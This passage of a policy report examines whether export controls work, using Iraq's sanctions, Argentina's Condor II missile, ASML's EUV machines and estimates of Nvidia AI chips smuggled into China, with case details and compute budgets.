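The best evidence on the result is the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), often called the Duelfer report. More than a thousand people searched Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003. They concluded that it had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after 1991, and they found only a few old chemical munitions from before 1990. According to the key findings reproduced by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Saddam Hussein still wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the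 ability to rebuild his weapons.

The embargo leaked throughout. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq earned $10.9 billion in illicit hard currency:

| Source | Estimated income |
|---|---|
| Oil trade with Jordan | $4.4 billion |
| Oil trade with Syria | $2.8 billion |
| Oil trade with Turkey | $0.7 billion |
| Surcharges and kickbacks under the UN oil programme | $1.7 billion |
| Private smuggling and trade with Egypt (the remainder) | about $1.3 billion |

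Most of this money came from deals between governments. Jordan depended on Iraqi oil, and in May 1991 the UN's sanctions committee "took note" of its imports, neither approving nor condemning them. Syria and Turkey paid about $6 a barrel less than the UN's authorised price. Syria could burn the cheap Iraqi oil at home and export its own at the market price. Syria was also more willing than Iraq's other neighbours to let military goods through.

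The kickbacks exploited a humanitarian programme called Oil-for-Food. From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on approved civilian goods, with the money held in a UN account. Iraq then asked its suppliers for 10% back. A company selling $1 million of medicine could price the contract at $1.1 million, collect that sum from the UN account and return $100,000 to Baghdad.

The budget of Iraq's military-industrial commission, a key buyer of forbidden goods, grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. Iraq bought conventional arms and dual-use equipment, including hundreds of old anti-aircraft missile engines for a rocket that flew further than the UN allowed.

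So much got through that the embargo on goods can't be the whole reason Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors did much of the disarming between 1991 and 1998. They supervised the destruction of nearly 700 tonnes of chemical agent and dismantled a nuclear programme much larger than outsiders had suspected. Iraq also destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991, which later made it hard for Iraqi officials to prove the weapons were gone.

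But the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002. During that time Iraq had porous borders and far more money than in the early 1990s, yet it did not restart the programmes on any significant scale. The most likely explanation is that Saddam wanted to be rid of the sanctions first. He also expected that to happen soon. *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the Duelfer report's chapter on money, opens with his prediction in January 2000 that the embargo would "corrode by itself". He may well have been right, since Duelfer thought that Saddam might still have been in power in 2004 if the attacks of 11 September 2001 had not happened.

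Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly for this result. National income per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, and inflation wiped out middle-class savings. UNICEF's rate of chronic malnutrition among children under five fell from 32% in 1996 to just over 20% by 1999 as Oil-for-Food supplies arrived. A 1999 survey implied roughly half a million excess child deaths, but surveys after 2003 found no rise on that scale. War damage and Saddam's delay in accepting a humanitarian programme also contributed to the suffering.

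Another problem was that outsiders couldn't see that the embargo had worked. By 2002 Iraq had gone four years without inspections, and it had a record of lying. The US and British governments therefore read the gaps in its accounts as evidence of hidden weapons, and invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Condor II and the missile controls

In the early 1980s, Argentina's air force began work on Condor II, a planned two-stage missile that would carry half a tonne about 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq provided money, and a network of European companies provided engineering.

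In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan and four European governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members agreed almost never to export a complete missile, or a major stage of one, that could carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They would consider sales of dual-use parts case by case. Like CoCom, the arrangement had no treaty and no means of enforcement beyond each member's own laws.

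The controls hurt Condor II because its suppliers were in the countries that had just agreed to them. The United States pressed European governments to restrain the companies involved. In 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California who was trying to send carbon materials to Egypt for use in missiles. Egypt withdrew soon afterwards, leaving Argentina with an unfinished missile it couldn't afford.

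Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, in the middle of hyperinflation. He needed American goodwill and foreign loans, and he wanted firmer control over the armed forces. His government cancelled the Condor II missile project in 1991, joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1993 and handed over the remaining components to be destroyed. The controls had slowed the project and raised its cost, but Menem ended it because he had more to gain from dropping it. A military government with healthier finances might have carried on.

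Iraq's case supports this reading. Iraq was a partner in the project and also lost Condor II, but it had already lengthened its Soviet-made Scuds to increase their range, and it fired dozens of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Iran and Pakistan bought missiles or missile technology from North Korea, which never joined the regime.

### The EUV machine

An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma hot enough to give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the machine's price at around $250 million. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but the machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

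In 2018, Washington began pressing the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's EUV chipmaking tools to China. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, did buy one, but the machine is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

That record came into dispute in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML of concerns that a machine had reached China. Officials said they had information, which they declined to show, that ASML had exported associated equipment, including systems for transporting the machines. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, report that ASML denied shipping any machine or any component specially designed for one.

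ASML has an obvious interest in denying that one of its EUV machines reached China, but its account is specific. An internal presentation described by Bloomberg lists 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. The machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company would notice if one stopped, and customers can't take one apart and reinstall it without ASML's help. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) adds that each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane and needs extensive installation and calibration. A secret delivery of a complete machine therefore seems very unlikely, though this evidence doesn't rule out deliveries of parts.

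### When China might replace it

Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. Reuters' sources said the team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), it produces EUV light but, as of August 2026, had not exposed a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made.

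The quality of the optics and the power of the light are two of the main obstacles. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its output as 15 watts. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, but ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. Each patch of a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so, other things being equal, a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long to expose it as a 600-watt source.

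Published dates for a Chinese machine vary by a decade or more, mainly because they refer to different milestones:

| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Low and colleagues | EUV machines in large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |
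| UBS | Viable alternative to ASML's machine | Not within a decade |

Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, argue that only large-scale commercial production matters, because a few chips made in a laboratory are weak evidence of when factories can make millions. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, 13 years before commercial production began. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, the bank UBS puts China's lithography programme at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004. At ASML's pace, China would make commercial chips in about 2041. It should be quicker, since it knows which approach works and has hired people who helped develop it, so the late 2030s seem a reasonable guess. Korean experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*,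 also doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. They suspect that some announcements of progress are meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that the controls are pointless.

China's nearer substitute is the older immersion machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times, a factory can print features that would otherwise need EUV, but this takes more steps and more chips tend to fail. China imported about 180 DUV machines of various types between 2021 and 2024. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling, July 2026) reports that China has also started making its own immersion machines. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 in a typical year. Many critical components of the Chinese machines still come from Japan. UBS expects high-volume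 production of these machines in two to five years, but Low and colleagues expect large-scale use only in the mid-2030s.

### Six conditions for success

These cases and the earlier ones suggest six conditions that make denial more likely to work. None is sufficient alone.

The first condition is that there are few suppliers, since a buyer needs only one of them to sell. If each supplier independently had a 5% chance per year of selling to a forbidden buyer, knowingly or not, the chance of a year without a sale would be 95% with one supplier, 86% with three, and about 5% with 59, the top of Belfield's range for nuclear dual-use goods. Having few suppliers is not always enough. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, few companies could make nine-axis milling machines, but the Soviet Union found one that would sell them.

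A control also works better when the target has no ready substitute, because it can at most force the target to use its next-best option. Iraq's next-best option was a longer-range Scud, which was good enough to bombard cities. India had a harder time after Russia, under American pressure, backed out in 1993 of teaching it to build rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen. Russia still sold India some finished engines, but India did not successfully fly one of its own until 2014.

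Large goods are hard to hide in transit, and goods that need servicing keep the buyer dependent on the maker after delivery. EUV machines are large and need servicing. Dependence on the maker is now being tested in China, where factories have been keeping older ASML machines in use with third-party engineers and grey-market parts, partly in case official support ends. Iran's American F-14 fighters are a less encouraging precedent for the controls. Washington cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for more than 40 years.

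The coalition also has to include everyone able to supply the good or pass it on. More than 150 countries supported the embargo on Iraq, but Iraq still got nearly three-quarters of its illicit income through trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt. Controlling EUV machines requires far fewer governments, but the Dutch government has to be one of them. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines for leading Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to follow. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the country would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Belfield's proposed chip agreement would reward members by letting only countries with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. Jordan had the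 opposite incentive under the Iraq embargo, because complying would have meant losing its oil.

Inspection after sale is the only one of the six conditions that can reveal what a buyer did with the goods. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but missed a large secret enrichment programme. After 1991, inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, and they dismantled the programme. So inspectors need the right to look in places the target hasn't declared. ASML's data link to its EUV machines can similarly show how buyers use them, at least while the machines stay connected.

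Controls work better when the target needs large or repeated supplies. If officials catch 20% of shipments, a smuggler has an 80% chance of getting one through but only an 11% chance of getting ten through without a loss (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A loss doesn't always close the route. The Khan network reportedly sent Libya another shipment two weeks after the BBC China seizure. In Iraq, the army needed constant resupply, and the Iraq Survey Group found that illicit money only slowed its decline. Biological weapons work, by contrast, needs only small facilities, so Duelfer thought that if the searchers had missed anything, it was most likely biological.

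By these standards, EUV machines are much easier to control than AI chips. Few companies make either, and China has no full substitute for the best of either. But chips pass through many resellers, fit in a suitcase, and need little from their maker once installed, and nobody routinely inspects them after sale. A frontier developer needs large, repeated supplies of chips, which makes controls more effective, but someone violating a halt might not.

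### Were the cases picked because they succeeded?

A list like this can mislead, because these cases are well known precisely because the controls worked. The same conditions may have been present in failures that nobody examined. There are also twice as many conditions as successes, and the EUV control meets nearly all of them, so that case can't show which ones matter.

The failures described earlier provide a partial check. The centrifuge trade had many suppliers and a buyer that needed parts for only one plant, while Russia's missile factories needed small, common chips that China would re-export. But CoCom had a broad coalition, and advanced computers came from few sources, yet useful numbers of them still reached the Soviet Union.

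A fairer test is to take every country outside the missile regime that was working on long-range missiles or space rockets in the late 1980s and see what happened. Argentina and South Africa gave up their missile programmes within a few years, and Brazil gave up its military ones. Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea kept going. All eight faced the same export rules, though some had better access to outside help. The three that stopped had no pressing external threat and wanted better relations with Washington, while the other five had dangerous enemies. On this evidence, motive predicts the outcome better than the controls do.

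The objection is weaker in the EUV case because SMIC had already ordered a machine from ASML, so without the controls China would not have needed to build its own. It might well not have built one by now even without them, since the machine is extraordinarily difficult to build, and Nikon and Canon never brought one to market although they faced no embargo.

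## How many AI chips have been smuggled to China, and by what routes?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's compute. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of the trade. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so smuggled chips could make up as little as a fifth of China's compute or more than half.

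The smuggling routes are much better documented than the number of chips smuggled. In most known cases, a company outside China bought the chips openly and someone then moved them to China. Defendants have admitted to only a small fraction of the estimated total. The rest of the estimate depends on unproven allegations and an assumption about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented in other countries.

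### Counting from both ends

Epoch AI made separate estimates of how many smuggled chips left the lawful supply chain and how many reached buyers in China. In theory the totals should match, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power.

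Epoch AI then discounts these figures. Some of the chips may never have reached China, so it counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. It also subtracts about 20% to account for inaccurate reports.

Finally, the study divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Its central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the study gives 60% as the upper end). This assumption is based partly on research into the detection of tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). The study's reasoning is that detection is more likely than for most smuggling because officials who catch a repeat offender usually learn about the earlier deals as well.

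The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Working backwards from the central estimate gives roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of real, detected smuggling after the discounts (530,000 × 0.245). The same figure implies a total of about 160,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected, 520,000 if 25% is detected, and 1.3 million if 10% is detected.

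Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips has been detected. Large schemes should be easier to find than small ones, and most of the known volume comes from two very large schemes, so officials and journalists may have found more than 25% of the total. But the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years before prosecutors made it public, and others of that size could be under investigation now. Prosecutors announced a further case worth $300 million five months after the study appeared.

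Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, and sellers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers averaging 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. The study also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, so the total in this example would be about 183,000.

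For 2025, the study allows for much larger sellers between April and July. The United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules, which made smuggled chips more attractive. The resale estimate for both years combined is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates using a simulation that drew a random value for every uncertain input, calculated both totals and averaged them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both estimates allow for a few very high values, which pull up the average. For example, if one draw is 500,000 and the other is 2 million, their simple average is 1.25 million, well above the middle of either estimate.

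Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, since a very high draw from one is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. The narrower range reflects a real gain in precision only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Here the errors partly overlap, because both estimates use several of the same cases, reported by the same journalists. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

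### Other estimates

The first detailed estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on that figure to produce an estimate that also covers 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

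| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each of which counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The two totals are closer when measured by number of chips, at 466,000 and 378,000.

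The three estimates are similar, but this is only weak confirmation because they share much of their method and evidence. ChinaTalk built on the 2024 figure, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the same assumptions about sellers. CNAS collected some evidence of its own, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can claim any stock they like.

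Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be due to ordinary differences in how the two countries record trade, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. Even so, a gap this large on one route fits a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands.

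Nobody seems to have published a separate estimate for 2026. When Epoch AI released its study in April, it thought smuggling could rise or fall. Smuggling had grown in 2025, but the US government had since loosened the rules for legal sales, and investigators had disrupted several large operations.

The most recent total is higher. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming about one kilowatt per chip. That is right for an H100 and its share of the data centre's equipment. Blackwell chips use more power each but do more computing per watt, so the number of chips could be lower and the number of H100-equivalents higher.

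A total of 1.5 million or more would be near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. Perhaps many chips arrived in 2026, or perhaps the detection rate is closer to 10% than 25%.

Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

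### What is alleged and what is admitted

The facts are much better established in some known cases than in others. The table shows the status of the main cases in early December 2026.

| Case | Size | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Malaysia and Indonesia | Under investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
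| Singapore servers | $390 million | Singapore and Malaysia | Three people charged with fraud |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Third countries | Charged |
| Taiwan | 74 servers delivered, 56 stopped | Indonesia, Japan or direct | Nine people charged |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100s | Not specified | Admitted |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Malaysia and Singapore | Charged |
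| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s | Not specified | Charged |

The largest case involves servers from the California company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The company is not a defendant and has since cut ties with all three.

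According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. That would be around 16,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures.

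Super Micro's compliance staff and US officials both inspected the buyer's warehouses, which prosecutors say the defendants had filled with thousands of non-working replica servers. In August 2025 the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

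Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. The plea makes the account of the method much more credible, but it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

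The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Congress is examining, is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing at least 136,000 chips. Those figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. But Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

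Those chips may have gone to China, or some may have been waiting to be installed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that data centres often keep servers in their boxes for weeks or months, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside the boxes.

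The US government released a timeline of its Megaspeed investigation in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed calls its business legitimate and lawful.

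C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the company needed licences for its purchases even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over servers containing the B300, a Blackwell chip. They allege that the group tried to send 130 servers to China and succeeded with 74, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty allegedly went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and then Hong Kong. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 would contain 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents.

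The Taiwanese case is small, but the accused include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. Nvidia staff must visit any customer that orders more than eight such servers, and prosecutors say the manager played a key part in approving the chips' release.

On 1 October, American agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. At $31,000 a chip, $300 million would be roughly 10,000 chips.

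The best-established quantity, 1,776 H100s, is also one of the smallest, at about 0.3% of the 660,000. Epoch AI's list takes this figure from the plea deal of Hao Global, a Houston company. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that the company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that officials seized over $50 million of chips in the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper.

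In the Singapore case, K. Shanmugam, the minister in charge, said in early 2025 that officials did not know "for certain" whether the servers had gone any further than Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions still includes about 15,600 chips from this case, so some of its entries are uncertain.

Chinese public records show some very small purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers with no official credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, going through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged $268,000 each, about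 the price of one eight-chip server.

These purchases and shipments total $15 million. The chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would be worth roughly $12 billion at the prices in the Super Micro case, about 800 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so its figures almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful for showing who buys the chips, since very few of the court cases identify the final user. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they could run trained models for a laboratory doing military research.

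### An ordinary sale with one extra step

Most of these cases begin with a sale that looks lawful. Until November 2026, an American exporter generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to a customer in Malaysia or Singapore, unless the customer was Chinese-owned or meant to send them on. In the Los Angeles case, according to EconoTimes, the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the Department of Justice accuses two people of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips this way. In the Houston case, investigators found that intermediaries instead bought the chips inside the United States and falsely claimed that the customers were American.

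The buyer also has to be plausible, though a small order needs less of a cover story than one for 10,000 chips. In the Tampa case, in which police arrested four people in November 2025, prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, an estate agency that had never completed a property deal (Fortune, 2025).

Cloud companies are one route for smuggling because they ordinarily buy thousands of chips. CNAS built its estimate around two kinds of smuggler. The first uses shell companies to buy small batches from resellers. The second sets up a real cloud company, orders large volumes from server makers or chip companies, and sends on only some of what it buys. The second kind is harder to catch because inspectors who visit will find a working data centre with real customers. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it is a smuggler of the second kind.

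The chips usually change hands in a third country, as they do in the trade with Russia. Repacking them there hides what they are. Chinese sellers told journalists that they labelled shipments as tea or toys. Prosecutors in Houston say that warehouse workers removed Nvidia's markings and applied labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". But smugglers don't always need a third country, since 16 of the Taiwanese servers allegedly went straight to China.

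The seller or the government may inspect the chips after delivery, but usually only once, at a time and place the buyer knows in advance. The people who set up the dummy servers in the Super Micro case exploited this. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a Chinese electrical appliance company ordered $120 million of servers through a broker. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet the study still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

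That order also shows why people take the risk. The buyer paid about $50,000 per H100, while the normal price was about $30,000. The difference was $48 million for the whole order, to be shared among everyone involved. Epoch AI puts typical black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

In the trade with Russia, the Western producer usually knows the least about the final buyer. In the largest chip cases, however, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro organised the false orders and that a manager at Nvidia approved the release of chips to smugglers. If they are right, some of the people responsible for turning away suspicious customers were helping them. The Toshiba–Kongsberg deal similarly depended on company insiders.

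### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that there was good evidence of smuggling. Grunewald recalls Jensen Huang saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence. That same month, investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

Two months later, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China within three months, and that the banned B200 was widely available there. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made little technical or financial sense because the company supports only authorised ones, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The lack of support probably does hurt buyers, but they were paying well above the normal price, so it can't have deterred them much. When Bloomberg published its Megaspeed investigation that December, Nvidia still said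 it had found no evidence of diversion, as Tom's Hardware noted.

Nvidia's position changed after a scandal about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of having worked with Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation. He returned to the job later that month and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

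Jensen Huang conceded less than the headlines suggested, and he gave no figure for the number of chips smuggled. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them. He said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof against it. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with his earlier denials, he answered that they were not lies, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

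He is partly right to distinguish Nvidia from its customers' customers. The company sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, and often has no direct dealings with the final user. But Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and catalogued its machines, and had serious enough doubts about the company to stop selling to it 18 months before the hearing. If prosecutors prove the charges against Nvidia's manager in Taiwan, at least one instance of smuggling will also have involved an Nvidia employee. Nvidia says it is working with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. The Korea Times reports that the company's top lawyer had testified separately the day before, and that the two accounts contradicted each other.

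## Have the chip controls held back Chinese AI despite the leaks?

The controls have almost certainly reduced the compute available to Chinese companies and have probably kept the best Chinese models somewhat further behind than they would otherwise be. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best American models are only six to nine months ahead. People who think the controls work tend to cite the compute gap, and those who think they have failed tend to cite the gap between models.

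### A budget of China's compute

Chinese companies get compute from legal imports, chips made in China, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates all four. The table uses its figures except for smuggling, where Epoch AI's estimate is more detailed.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
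| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | about 3 million | – |

ChinaTalk's own total, which assumes less smuggling, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, though with errors this large the match could be luck. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far below the table's figure of 2 million physically in China.

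Nvidia designed most of the lawful imports to fit under the American limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips, and Washington took a year to ban them. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. They count for only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The table therefore reflects China's capacity for training better than its capacity for serving users.

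According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest comparison of the two countries, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The table's figure of 2 million H100-equivalents is consistent with this, since it is about 10% of the roughly 20 million that existed at the time. Both figures count chips by location. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's raises its share to about 15% and reduces the American advantage from seven to one to a little under five to one.

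### Chinese chips with foreign parts

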